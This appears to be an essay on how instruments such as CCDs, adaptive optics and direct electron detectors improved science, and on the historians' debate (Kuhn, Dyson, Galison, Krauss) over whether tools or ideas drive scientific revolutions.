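Electronic cameras and adaptive optics, which improved telescopes without enlarging them, came largely from outside astronomy. Similarly, faster pumps came from suppliers to the lamp industry, and magnet wire came from metal companies. To measure such contributions, a researcher can take one jump in an instrument's performance, list the components that made it possible, and trace who developed each one and for what purpose. A component from outside still counts as an outside contribution even if the instrument's builders adapted it heavily. This method can't divide credit among the components, because a gain that needs several of them disappears if any one is missing.

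### A memory chip on a telescope

Astronomers used photographic plates for about a century. The best emulsions recorded only two or three percent of the light that hit them, according to *Sky on a Chip* (1987) by Janesick and Blouke, two engineers who worked on the plates' replacement, the *charge-coupled device* (CCD). A CCD, a light-sensitive silicon chip, recorded 50 to 70 percent or more. *The Invention and Early History of the CCD* (Smith, 2009) gives 90 percent for CCDs and 5 percent for film. Both sets of figures imply a gain of about twentyfold. To collect twenty times as much light, a telescope would need about 4.5 times the aperture diameter. At the rate of growth Racine found for mirrors, that increase would take about a century.

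George Smith and Willard Boyle invented the CCD at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, for reasons unrelated to astronomy. Another division was working on magnetic bubbles, a form of computer memory, and a vice president threatened to move resources to that work unless Boyle's semiconductor division came up with a competing device. On 17 October 1969 Boyle and Smith sketched one on a blackboard in about an hour, and within a week Bell Laboratories had built and tested it. AT&T also wanted a solid-state camera for its Picturephone, a video telephone that it expected to sell in large numbers.

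A CCD is a grid of tiny capacitors. Light frees electrons in the silicon, and each capacitor collects the electrons freed near it. Changing voltages then move these packets of charge from one capacitor to the next until they reach an amplifier, which measures them one at a time. In the first chips, some electrons got stuck on the way, at defects where the silicon meets its oxide layer. A packet that loses 0.1 percent of its charge at each of a thousand steps arrives with only 37 percent of it, while one that loses 0.001 percent per step arrives with 99 percent. Boyle and Smith greatly reduced these losses by moving the charge below the surface.

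NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory began developing CCDs for space cameras in 1972, with Texas Instruments as the manufacturer. In 1976 astronomers tried an experimental chip on the 5-metre telescope at Palomar. Caltech's *The Early History of CCDs at Palomar* puts the faintest objects recorded with television-type tubes at about magnitude 23.5 and the chip's limit at 25.5. Higher magnitudes are fainter, and five magnitudes are a factor of 100 in brightness, so the chip could record objects about six times fainter.

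For the Hubble Space Telescope's camera, JPL had to reduce the electronic noise of the CCD chip from 25 or 30 electrons per reading to 15. Caltech's *Camera Ready (Telescope Not)* describes how engineers spent months removing about a dozen sources of noise and got the noise down to 12 electrons. Each electron of noise shortened the telescope's reach by about half a billion light years. By the time Hubble was launched in 1990, about 70 American telescopes on the ground also had CCDs.

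Photographic plates remained useful for imaging large areas of sky because CCDs had so few pixels. A typical chip of 1987 had 163,840, and Janesick and Blouke estimate that even coarse 35 mm film resolved the equivalent of 25 million.

The CCD clearly came to telescopes from outside astronomy. Its later improvements are harder to classify, since astronomers such as James Westphal and James Gunn built cameras and pushed for better chips. But they and the engineers learned mostly about silicon and wiring, and hardly any of that knowledge came from observing the sky.

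### Adaptive optics and a military secret

Turbulent air bends starlight by amounts that change many times a second. As a result, a large ground-based telescope normally shows detail no finer than about 0.5 to 1 arcsecond (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), however good its mirror. Without the air, a 10-metre telescope could show detail of about 0.05 arcseconds in near-infrared light.

In 1953 Horace Babcock, an astronomer at the Mount Wilson and Palomar observatories, suggested continuously measuring the atmosphere's distortion of starlight and cancelling it with a reflecting surface that changes shape. He had in mind the Eidophor, a television projector in which an electron beam shapes a film of oil. According to *Adaptive Optics for Extremely Large Telescopes* (2018), nobody could test the idea until the early 1970s. In modern adaptive optics, a sensor measures the light of a guide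 star, a computer calculates the correction, and small actuators apply it by bending a thin mirror.

The American military paid for much of the early development of adaptive optics, partly because it wanted sharp pictures of satellites. By 1982 it had a working system on a 1.6-metre telescope on Maui. Astronomers tested their first system, COME-ON, on a 1.52-metre telescope in the late 1980s, according to *Adaptive Optics for Astronomy* (2012).

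Few objects in the sky have a suitable guide star. For the Subaru Telescope in Hawaii, the star must be magnitude 11 or brighter and within half an arcminute of the target (*Subaru Telescope*, 2021). Somewhat more than a million stars are that bright, and circles of that radius around all of them would cover less than one percent of the sky.

The solution was to make an artificial star with a laser. One type of laser makes sodium atoms glow in a layer of the atmosphere about 90 km up, and the sensor uses that glow as its guide star. Scientists working for the military had the idea first but kept it secret. Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie in France proposed it openly in 1985. Robert Fugate had developed the technique in New Mexico during the 1980s. According to Duffner's Air Force history, *Revolutionary Imaging*, he announced the results to the American Astronomical Society in May 1991, when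 the government declassified much of the work.

Many accounts treat declassification as a turning point, and *Multiconjugate Adaptive Optics for Astronomy* (2020) reports that astronomical adaptive optics accelerated after it in the 1990s. But the first results with laser guide stars came slowly. In *Astronomical Science with Laser Guide Star Adaptive Optics*, Liu counted 23 scientific papers by May 2006, with about one a year from 1995 to 2004 and then about one a month, largely because of a new system on one of the 10-metre Keck telescopes. Astronomers took more than a decade to turn the military's results into a routine tool. During that time, the US National Science Foundation paid for much of the work on lasers and instruments, according to *Enabling Discoveries* (2020).

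Even with a laser, the system must also track a natural star, because the laser beam shakes along with the telescope that sends it out and so can't reveal the telescope's own jitter.

Adaptive optics passes the closed-link test for its idea but not for its parts. Babcock knew what to correct because he had studied images in telescopes, but he couldn't build the corrector. Lasers, fast computers and most of the early engineering came from outside astronomy. Astronomers couldn't use the military's designs while they were secret.

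### Electron microscopes that count electrons

In *cryo-electron microscopy* (cryo-EM), biologists freeze proteins in a thin film of ice, photograph many copies with an electron microscope, and combine the pictures into a three-dimensional structure. The electrons destroy the protein, so the microscope can use only a few thousand per square nanometre, and the detector must record as many of those as possible.

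The standard measure of a detector is *detective quantum efficiency* (DQE), the fraction of the information in the arriving electrons that survives in the recorded image. For fine detail in a 300,000-volt microscope, film has a DQE of roughly a third. CCD cameras, which had greatly improved telescopes, reached only about a tenth. High-energy electrons damage a CCD, so a layer of phosphor first converted them into light. Both the electrons and the light spread sideways in the phosphor, which blurred the image.

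*Direct electron detectors* have no phosphor. An electron passes through a thin silicon chip and leaves a small trail of charge close to where it entered. The amount of charge varies a lot from one electron to the next. The best detectors read the chip hundreds of times a second, fast enough to record each electron separately, and count each as one however much charge it leaves. Their DQE for fine detail is half or more. Raising the DQE from a tenth to a half gives as much information as using five times as many electrons with the old camera, without the extra damage.

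Before these detectors, cryo-EM could show the arrangement of atoms only in very symmetrical objects such as some viruses. For most other proteins and protein complexes, its resolution was about 0.5 nm or worse. In December 2013 a group in San Francisco published the structure of TRPV1, a protein that senses heat, at 0.34 nm, fine enough to trace the protein chain. By 2020 two groups had reached about 0.12 nm with a very stable protein, enough to see individual atoms. Both groups also had better electron sources and energy filters, so the detector doesn't explain all of the later gain.

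The detectors' technology came largely from camera chips and particle physics. Around 2000, physicists in Strasbourg adapted a type of consumer camera chip to track particles in future colliders, and ordinary chip factories could make the adapted version. Microscopists in Cambridge then worked with Britain's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, which builds particle detectors, on a version for electron microscopes. Lawrence's old laboratory at Berkeley helped develop another.

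Microscopists supplied one essential piece of knowledge. In 1995 Richard Henderson in Cambridge calculated that cryo-EM images carried much less information than physics allowed, and concluded that they needed more contrast. Part of the loss came from the sample moving under the beam. A detector that records a rapid series of frames lets a computer line them up and remove much of this blur. Henderson's diagnosis was a case of microscopy helping to improve its own instrument, although the detector chips came from outside the field.

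### What von Hippel counted

In 1976 Eric von Hippel, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a study that seems to support the opposite conclusion. He examined 111 innovations in four types of instrument: gas chromatographs, which separate mixtures; nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometers, which identify molecules by how their nuclei respond to a magnetic field; ultraviolet spectrophotometers, which measure how much light a sample absorbs; and transmission electron microscopes. For each innovation he asked whether a user or a manufacturer had built and tested the first working version.

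Users built the original version of all four instruments, as well as the first version of 36 of the 44 major improvements and 32 of the 46 minor ones whose origin von Hippel could establish. Together these make up 77 percent of the innovations with a known source. Manufacturers usually came in later, to make the user's prototype more reliable and easier to produce. BBVA OpenMind's *Innovation by Users* reports a similar figure from von Hippel's later work, about 80 percent for the most important instrument innovations.

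Von Hippel looked only at improvements that manufacturers went on to sell, so his figures leave out those that stayed in one laboratory. The larger limitation is that he recorded who first built a device but not where its components came from. When Gunn and Westphal put a Texas Instruments chip into a camera at Palomar, his method would correctly count the camera as a user innovation, and tracing the components would correctly count the chip as an outside input. Scientists typically decide what an instrument needs and assemble it from parts that others developed for other purposes.

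### From observatories to machine shops and chip factories

Instruments also improved the industries that supplied their parts. In *Scientific instrumentation and university research*, Rosenberg (1992) drew attention to instruments that begin in one science and move to others and to industry. Physicists, for example, first detected NMR in bulk matter in 1945–46 to study atomic nuclei, chemists adopted it to work out the structure of molecules, and doctors now use it for MRI. In a 1994 book chapter with the same title, Rosenberg describes new instruments as a central and neglected result of basic research at universities, but calls his account exploratory.

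In *The transverse science and technology culture*, the sociologists Shinn and Joerges describe people who specialise in this kind of transfer. They work between universities, companies and the state, and design general-purpose instruments that many fields can adapt.

*Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2020) traces a much older example. To measure a star's position, an astronomer turned a fine screw to move the star's image exactly onto a telescope's cross-hairs, then read the angle from a finely divided scale, so both the screw and the scale had to be very accurate. In the late eighteenth century, the London instrument maker Jesse Ramsden cut screws of unprecedented accuracy and used them in a machine for dividing the scales of sextants, in which each turn of the screw set the distance to the next mark. Kelly and Ó Gráda put the improvement in astronomical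 measurement since the sixteenth century at 10,000-fold in one passage and 100,000-fold in another. The second figure is closer to their growth rate of 3.5 percent a year over 350 years.

Engineers needed the same accuracy to make machine parts. Flattening iron by hand with hammer, chisel and file cost 12 shillings per square foot. A planing machine did it for a penny, 1/144 of the cost. At Joseph Whitworth's factory in Manchester, work accurate to a sixteenth of an inch was considered nearly perfect in the 1830s, but by the 1850s his machines were accurate to a ten-thousandth.

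Astronomy's contribution to this is less certain. Henry Maudslay, who trained many of the leading toolmakers, may have copied Ramsden's published design for a screw-cutting lathe, but the only evidence is that the design was famous and resembled his. There is better evidence that skilled workers changed industries. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that cotton mills had taken so many of London's clockmakers and instrument makers that he could hardly find any. The money and demand also came from textiles. By the late 1830s Britain had 150,000 power looms, which needed identical replacement parts.

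The smallest features on a chip are too fine for an ordinary light microscope, so manufacturers measure them with scanning electron microscopes during production. When a chip is faulty, they cut thin slices from it and examine them in transmission electron microscopes. Electron beams also draw the patterns on the masks used to print chips.

### Does a loop through the whole economy count?

Some of these flows eventually benefit the field they came from. Maudslay cut a five-foot screw with 50 turns to the inch for calibrating instruments at the Royal Observatory, and received £1,000 for it. Astronomy had helped create a demand for accurate screws, industry had become better at making them, and an observatory then benefited from the improvement. Similarly, electron microscopes help factories make chips, and better chips give microscopes better detectors and faster computers.

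Such circles are instrument loops on a loose definition, but one weak link makes the whole loop weak, because the strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in electron microscopes makes chips 0.05 percent better, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips makes microscopes 0.5 percent better. The original improvement then makes microscopes a further 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025, percent better. These numbers are invented, but the first link is probably weak in reality too, because chip progress also depends on lithography, materials, design software and the large sums that customers pay for chips.

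Such a loop therefore seems better counted as part of the economy, with the part that comes back treated as an outside input to the instrument. The people who build the instrument can't speed up the loop by working harder on their own science. Astronomers could not have got the CCD earlier by building more telescopes, since its invention depended on advances in silicon and on a budget dispute at Bell Laboratories. The classification would change if the instrument's users made up most of the supplier's market, or if the instrument were the main limit on the supplier's progress. Both conditions are worth checking in each case, including AI, which relies on chips and electric power from other industries.

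## Historians' arguments over tools and ideas in scientific revolutions

Tracing an instrument's components shows where they came from, but not how much instruments matter to science as a whole. If new ideas start most large changes in science, instruments mainly fill in details, and an instrument loop will rarely produce a finding worth building on. Historians and philosophers have argued about this for more than sixty years, mostly in response to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962).

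### Kuhn's cycle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) summarises the account of Kuhn, who trained as a physicist before he turned to history. In his account, a science matures when its researchers accept a few solved problems as models of good work. Kuhn called such a set of models a *paradigm*, and research that follows it *normal science*. Normal scientists solve puzzles and don't look for surprises, but their work is so detailed that some results don't fit the paradigm. If the best researchers keep failing to explain these *anomalies*, the community loses confidence and enters a *crisis*, in which people take rival approaches seriously. A scientific revolution happens when one rival wins over a leading group and the paradigm changes. It usually brings few new data, and scientists rearrange familiar material. Kuhn thought the two sides then lacked common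 standards for settling their argument.

In *Structure*, Kuhn remarks that some scientists, from Tycho Brahe to Ernest Lawrence, became famous for precise and reliable ways of measuring things people already knew about. Precise measurement also plays a large part in finding anomalies during normal science. But Kuhn thought that a measurement means little until researchers have a theory to guide what they look for.

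Kuhn formed this view early. *Practice All the Way Down*, by the Harvard historian of science Peter Galison, reconstructs its development from notebooks and letters. In 1949 Kuhn was reading the child psychologist Jean Piaget, and noted that numbers come last, both when a child learns about speed and when a science develops. He told a psychoanalyst that most progress in physical science before 1750 came from thinking differently about familiar experience, and that many famous experiments were demonstrations to convince sceptics. In lectures of 1951, he argued that Galileo could not have got his law of falling bodies by rolling balls down a slope, because physicists at Harvard had needed the best modern machine tools and over $500 to make the experiment work. He was probably wrong, because in 1961 the historian Thomas Settle rebuilt the slope with simple materials and a water clock and got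 results good enough to support the law.

Galison thinks Kuhn's own work in physics shaped his theory of scientific revolutions. Kuhn's thesis refined a method for calculating the properties of metals, some twenty years after the creation of quantum mechanics, and his wartime work was mostly estimating how well transmitters would jam German radar. He never worked at MIT's large radar laboratory, whose physicists went on to build new instruments. This background may explain his view of physics, but it doesn't show that he was mistaken.

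Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher of science, objected more directly when he read the manuscript in 1961. He told Kuhn that "classical physics" had never been a single paradigm, since physicists had always disagreed within it, for instance over whether forces act at a distance or only by contact.

### Dyson's tally

Freeman Dyson, a theoretical physicist at Princeton, argued in *Imagined Worlds* (1997) that Kuhn had misled a generation into thinking that all revolutions start with concepts. Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions* reprints the same argument from a talk Dyson gave in honour of the mathematician George Green. A *concept-driven revolution* explains old things in new ways, while a *tool-driven revolution* discovers new things that someone then has to explain. Besides quantum mechanics, Dyson counted six concept-driven revolutions in five hundred years, which he named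 after Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein. He counted about twenty tool-driven ones, and his two main examples are Galileo's use of the telescope and the discovery of the structure of DNA with X-rays.

Dyson also claimed that Kuhn had generalised from quantum mechanics alone, which is wrong. Kuhn had published a book on Copernicus in 1957, and his 1951 lectures were about Galileo, Lavoisier and Dalton.

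Dyson's tally is hard to check because he did not list the other tool-driven revolutions. It also depends on how large a change has to be to count as a revolution. The seven concept-driven revolutions are all enormous, but Kuhn allowed that a tiny speciality can have a revolution that even neighbouring fields don't notice. If revolutions that small were counted, there would be far more than seven concept-driven ones and probably far more than twenty tool-driven ones, and nobody knows what the ratio would be.

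Fifteen years later, Dyson (2012) took a softer position in *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?*, writing that Kuhn and Galison each gave a partial view of science. He thought that ideas had led physics from 1900 to 1930, and that the first half of the twentieth century fitted Kuhn's picture and the second half Galison's. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, responding in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, suggested that tools matter more in sciences with complicated subjects, because theorists can rarely calculate the behaviour of a large molecule or a cell from first principles. He also thought that idea-led and tool-led progress alternate, so that after several tool-led periods a field becomes ready for a unifying idea.

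### Craftsmen, experimenters and a brick wall

Derek de Solla Price, the historian of science at Yale, had already made a case for the craftsmen in a 1983 lecture, "Of Sealing Wax and String", which *Natural History* printed in January 1984, after his death. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *Derek J. de Solla Price*, the lecture was about the unsung people "with brains in their fingertips" who often brought about major breakthroughs. Price had started out at sixteen as a laboratory assistant and later patented an improved optical pyrometer, which measures the temperature of hot metal from its glow. Dyson sided with the tools even though he was a theorist, so scholars don't always favour the kind of work they did themselves.

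In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking wrote that experiment has a life of its own. He was arguing against philosophers such as Karl Popper, who held that theory dominates experimental work from the first plans to the finishing touches. Hacking accepted that many experiments test theories, but pointed out that experimenters also produce and study effects that no theory has predicted. For example, opticians measured and used Fraunhofer's dark lines for 45 years before anyone could explain them.

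In *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, Galison (1988) turned these claims into a picture of how science changes. The logical positivists, philosophers of the 1920s and 1930s, thought that observations pile up steadily while theories come and go. Kuhn and his allies thought that a break in theory also breaks the observations that depend on it. Galison separates theory, experiment and instruments into three layers, each with its own breaks, like rows of bricks. A bricklayer staggers the joints because the wall would split if they lined up. When physicists change their theory, the instruments and the skill of using them usually continue and keep the science together.

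Physicists who disagreed about whether cathode rays were particles still agreed on how to pump out a tube and read a gauge. J. J. Thomson could therefore show that leftover gas explained Hertz's failure to deflect the rays with an electric field. The two sides had more common ground than Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions suggests. In accelerator physics, major changes in the machines and in theory came at different times. Phase stability transformed the machines in 1945 without changing any theory of matter, and particle energies kept rising along the same trend in the 1970s while physicists adopted the theory of quarks.

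Galison's book *Image and Logic* (1997) applies this approach to particle detectors. It follows two traditions of instrument builders, one that made pictures of single events, for example with cloud chambers, in which particles leave visible tracks, and one that counted events electronically. Builders in each tradition passed their skills from one generation of detectors to the next, largely regardless of what theorists were doing, until the two traditions merged in detectors that produce electronic pictures. Dyson considered the book the best statement of the tool-led view, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease*. But Galison had written in 1988 that he did not want to replace the dominance of theory with the dominance of technology. He says the laboratory leads in some periods, as in the first years of high-temperature superconductors,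 and theory leads in others, as with string theory in the 1980s.

### Copernicus and the telescope

Dyson counts the new astronomy twice in his tally, once for Copernicus's idea and once for Galileo's telescope. Copernicus published his Sun-centred system in 1543, 66 years before astronomers had telescopes, and few people paid attention to it for half a century. Johannes Kepler then made its most important correction when he used Tycho Brahe's naked-eye measurements to work out that Mars moves in an ellipse.

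The telescope gave astronomers evidence they couldn't get with the naked eye. In Ptolemy's ancient Earth-centred system, Venus is always closer to Earth than the Sun is, so its sunlit side mostly faces away from us and it should never look more than a crescent. In 1610 Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which meant it had to circle the Sun. This ruled out Ptolemy's system but not Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a fixed Earth.

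If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Brahe looked for this shift and found none, but his measurements were good only to about one arcminute. The star 61 Cygni shifts by about 0.3 arcseconds to either side, roughly 1/200 of that. Friedrich Bessel measured it in 1838 with an instrument from Fraunhofer's workshop. James Bradley had found a different sign of the Earth's motion in 1728, also with a telescope.

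Without the telescope, astronomers would probably still have accepted Copernicus's system eventually, because Newton's theory of gravity makes little sense with a heavy Sun circling a light Earth, but they would have waited much longer for direct evidence. If Copernicus had never proposed his system, Galileo would still have seen the phases of Venus, and someone would have had to conclude that Venus orbits the Sun, but might well have stopped at Brahe's system.

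### Quantum mechanics and the lines of hydrogen

Quantum mechanics is the standard example of a concept-driven revolution, but the old things it explained were mostly results from instruments. Anders Ångström measured the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen gives off, and in 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for them:

λ = 364.5 nm × n² / (n² − 4)

The formula gives 656 nm for n = 3 and 486 nm for n = 4. Fraunhofer had labelled these lines C and F and used them to measure glass. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained the formula by supposing that hydrogen's electron can have only certain energies.

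Galison contrasts two philosophers' readings of Balmer's formula. Carl Hempel saw its history as a model of how science works, from measurement to formula to theory. Imre Lakatos thought science would hardly have been delayed without Balmer, because Planck, Rutherford, Einstein and Bohr would have arrived at a theory from which the formula follows. Lakatos may be right about Balmer, but the route he describes also depended on instruments. Max Planck found his radiation law in 1900 after colleagues in Berlin had measured infrared radiation that the previous law didn't fit. Ernest Rutherford proposed the atomic nucleus because a few alpha particles bounced back from thin metal foil.

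It is therefore hard to see how physicists could have reached quantum mechanics in the 1920s without those measurements. But they also needed ideas to explain them. Balmer's formula had given accurate numbers for 28 years before Bohr explained why it worked.

### The double helix

Dyson counted the discovery of DNA's structure as a revolution driven by tools. X-rays that pass through an ordered material spread out in a pattern that depends on the spacing of its atoms. In 1952, Rosalind Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling in London took very clear photographs of the pattern from DNA fibres. But like the patterns in electron ptychography, such a photograph lacks the phase of the waves, so nobody could calculate the structure from it directly. Francis Crick and two colleagues had worked out what pattern a helix should produce, and the photographs matched it. They showed a helix that repeats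 every 3.4 nm, with a step every 0.34 nm, or ten steps per turn.

Crick and James Watson worked out the rest of DNA's structure in 1953 by building models. Watson noticed that DNA's four chemical units form two pairs with the same overall shape, so either pair fits as a rung between two chains. The order of units on one chain therefore determines the order on the other, which suggested how a gene could be copied.

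In this case there is evidence of what happens without the tool. Early in 1953 Linus Pauling, probably the best structural chemist alive, published an incorrect three-chain structure for DNA based on older and poorer photographs. Watson and Crick had made a similar mistake in 1951. As for the idea, Aaron Klug later studied Franklin's notebooks and concluded that she had come close to the answer herself. Without Watson's base pairing, the structure would probably have come somewhat later, and in several steps.

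Dyson's classification of the double helix as a tool-driven revolution is doubtful. X-ray diffraction was essential to the discovery, but the double helix explained an old thing, the inheritance of traits, in a new way, which by Dyson's own definition makes it a concept-driven revolution too.

### Relativity and railway clocks

Textbooks often say that Einstein's special relativity of 1905 followed from failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Galison rejects this as potted history and also points to a different technology, synchronised clocks. In *Einstein's Time* (Galison and Burnett, 2003), he describes how railways and mapmakers in the late nineteenth century needed clocks in different places to agree. Switzerland was a centre of this industry, and Einstein worked at the Swiss patent office, where inventors sent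 designs for clocks linked by electric signals.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré served at the Bureau des Longitudes in Paris, whose surveyors compared distant clocks by telegraph to find longitudes. They had to correct for the signal's travel time, τ. If the two clocks differ by Δ, a signal in one direction gives an apparent difference of Δ + τ and a signal in the other gives Δ − τ, so the average is Δ. The correction matters because an error of a tenth of a second shifts a longitude by 46 metres at the equator. In 1898 Poincaré wrote that simultaneity is nothing more than the result of such an exchange, and in 1900 he brought the procedure into physics.

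Einstein went further and argued that observers who move relative to one another will disagree about which events happen at the same time, even if each follows this procedure correctly. For two clocks a distance L apart on a train moving at speed v, the disagreement is vL/c², where c is the speed of light. If the clocks are 300 metres apart and the train moves at 30 metres per second, the disagreement is about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too small for any clock of 1905 to detect.

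Galison says coordinated clocks did not cause Einstein's theory. He thinks technology, philosophy and physics were all dealing with simultaneity at the time, and that none drove the others. Some historians of physics responded coldly even to this cautious argument, according to Physics World's *Railways and the roots of relativity*.

I think relativity could have come without the clock networks, since Einstein's main worry was a conflict between the principles of electromagnetism and motion. But the networks were not enough to produce it. Telegraph surveyors used the signal procedure routinely through the 1890s and saw it only as a correction to their maps. Better clocks later helped test the theory. In 1971 Joseph Hafele and Richard Keating flew caesium clocks round the world on airliners and found time differences that agreed with relativity.

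### What counts as a revolution

The verdicts above depend on how a revolution is defined. The historian I. B. Cohen proposed four tests, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. First, the scientists involved must see themselves as revolutionaries and their contemporaries must agree. Second, the documents of the time must show a revolution. Third, later historians must judge that there was one, and fourth, so must later scientists in the field. By these tests Copernicus made no revolution, because hardly anyone noticed one at the time. Nor did Planck in 1900, since Kuhn found little evidence that Planck saw his work as revolutionary. Others think that a revolution can take a century and that people can recognise it only afterwards.

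Kuhn and Dyson also use the word "revolution" differently. For Kuhn, a revolution has to overthrow an established way of working, so finding Jupiter's moons is at most an anomaly that leads to one. For Dyson, finding a large number of new things is enough. It could therefore be true both that most revolutions in Dyson's sense begin with tools and that all revolutions in Kuhn's sense end with a change of concepts. The remaining disagreement is about how long a change would have been delayed without a particular tool or idea. The four cases suggest that the missing piece was sometimes a tool and sometimes an idea.

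An instrument loop needs both tools and ideas. It starts with a finding made with an instrument, and Dyson, Price and Hacking are right that such findings often come before any theory of them. To turn the finding into a design principle, someone then has to understand why the instrument behaves as it does. The vacuum gauge and laser cooling both followed this order. Researchers had measurements that didn't fit their expectations, and then an explanation (Nottingham's X-rays, or the corrected theory of cooling) showed them what to change.

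The second link can rely on quite modest theory. Fraunhofer could make better lenses without explaining the dark lines, because opticians already had the rule for combining two kinds of glass.

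## Counts of discoveries that depended on new instruments

Dyson gave only a tally, but Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has listed 761 major discoveries. Since 2024 he has published a series of papers and a book on what these discoveries have in common. The publications mostly concern the first link of an instrument loop, from the instrument to the finding, and contain little about the return link, from the finding to a better instrument.

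### How Krauss chose and coded the discoveries

Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, began with all 533 scientific discoveries that won a Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022. To cover discoveries that came before the prize or never won it, he added 228 more, after removing duplicates, from seven textbooks that each list 100 great scientists or discoveries from all fields and periods. He then read the main publication behind each discovery, which for the laureates was the prize-winning paper. He recorded whether the researchers collected observations, whether they ran an experiment, whether they formulated and tested a hypothesis, and whether they used a "sophisticated" method or instrument, meaning one that extends people's senses or their reasoning.

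Of the 761 discoveries, 94 percent involved observation, 81 percent hypothesis testing and 75 percent an experiment. Only 71 percent involved all three, so more than a quarter did not follow the textbook scientific method. But every Nobel-winning discovery used a sophisticated method or instrument. Statistical methods contributed to 62 percent of all discoveries, and centrifuges, X-ray diffraction and spectrometers to at least 10 percent each. Krauss concludes that discovery in modern science requires such tools.

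According to Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026), scientists reported a lucky moment in about one in six of the same discoveries. These lucky discoveries tended to come soon after a new tool, and he argues that other researchers with the same tool could have made them. His *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (2025) is a separate study of more than 350 fields, and it traces each one to a new method or tool. About a quarter of the fields are centred on the tool itself, such as laser physics and X-ray crystallography.

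Krauss also uses the list to argue against Kuhn. In *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, he found that scientists had completely abandoned only 1 percent of the discoveries, and none of the major methods or fields. He takes this as evidence that science accumulates and does not go through revolutions.

The numbers support this argument less strongly than they appear to. Modern textbooks and prize committees choose discoveries that are accepted at the time, so a list built from them will contain few abandoned theories. Many physicists before Joule thought heat was a weightless fluid called caloric. This was a serious theory for decades, but it would not appear in a modern list of great discoveries. "Completely abandoned" is also a very strict standard. Astronomers stopped using the 150-foot telescopes of the seventeenth century but kept using other telescopes, so telescopes would not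 count as abandoned. The survival of instruments is also consistent with Galison's picture, in which instruments usually continue while theories change.

### A share of 100 percent

The finding that every Nobel-winning discovery used a sophisticated method depends on a definition so broad that it is hard to imagine a prize-winning paper that would not meet it. The definition includes mathematics, so Roger Penrose's 1965 proof that black holes can form counts, although it involved no observation or experiment. John Nash's work on game theory counts for the same reason.

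A comparison with ordinary research would show whether the result means anything. By the rules of probability,

P(major | tool) / P(major) = P(tool | major) / P(tool)

In Krauss's count, every major discovery used a sophisticated method. To find how much more likely a paper is to be a major discovery if it uses one, we divide that share, 1, by the share of all papers that use one. If 98 percent of all papers do, which is plausible under his definition, the ratio is 1/0.98, and a paper that uses such a method is only about 2 percent more likely than the average paper to be a major discovery. The share for all papers can't be estimated from Krauss's list because it contains only major discoveries.

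In *The Engine of Scientific Discovery*, Krauss (2026) makes the stronger claim that scientists made every one of the discoveries by first developing a *new* method or instrument. That would be much more informative, but his related paper, *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026), counts a tool as new if it was recently developed and the researchers were the first to apply it to their problem. Most original research applies something to a problem for the first time, and coders have a lot of discretion over what counts as "recently" developed.

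### How soon discoveries follow a new instrument

In the book, Krauss also estimates that the average delay between a tool and the discovery it made possible was 30 years in the nineteenth century, 21 years in the first half of the twentieth and 10 years in the second half, and says it has since fallen to 6.

The astrophysicist Martin Harwit had found short delays in astronomy much earlier. In *Cosmic Discovery* (1981) he listed 43 cosmic phenomena, such as pulsars and gamma-ray bursts, and recorded how astronomers had found each one. Most of the important discoveries followed a technical innovation, usually within about five years. Harwit also concluded that a new instrument soon exhausts its capacity for discovery, and that many discoveries used equipment designed for the military. The American Vela satellites, for example, were monitoring for secret nuclear tests when they detected gamma-ray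 bursts. Under the closed-link test, much of what improved astronomy was therefore an outside input.

One advantage of Harwit's count over Krauss's is that he tried to estimate how many phenomena were still undiscovered. The more often astronomers find the same phenomena again by unrelated techniques, the fewer there probably are left to find. On this basis he estimated that they had found about a third of the total. The estimate depends on what counts as a separate phenomenon, which he decided himself.

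Short delays may be weaker evidence than they seem that new instruments trigger discoveries, partly because the delay depends on which tool the coder picks. A coder who always picks the most recent improvement will always find short delays. Krauss cites the discovery of capillaries in 1661 as almost inevitable once the right tool existed. The delay was about sixty years if counted from the first compound microscopes, around 1600, but probably very short if counted from the particular microscope that Marcello Malpighi used.

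Short delays can also arise by chance. Suppose that laboratories replace an instrument every twelve years, and that discoveries happen at random times unrelated to the replacements. The average discovery will then come six years after the latest instrument. If tools were replaced every sixty years in the nineteenth century, the average would have been 30. The averages that Krauss reports could therefore result from faster replacement alone. The timing of discoveries between replacements would distinguish the two explanations. If new instruments trigger discoveries, most should come in the first few years after each replacement and few just before the next one. Harwit's finding that instruments soon exhaust their capacity is evidence of this pattern, but only for astronomy. Astronomers can use a new detector on the first night, whereas biologists often need years to learn how to prepare specimens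 for a new microscope.

### Three million ordinary papers

The discoveries Krauss studied are all famous, so they can't show whether ordinary research is changing too. In June 2026, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann reported on 3,117,335 papers from 1980 to 2019 in the Web of Science database, in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*. The papers came from five citation levels in each year, from the most cited 1 percent to the least cited 1 percent. A computer program identified the *methods papers*, whose main contribution is a new method. The share of methods papers rose from about 20 percent to about 40 percent.

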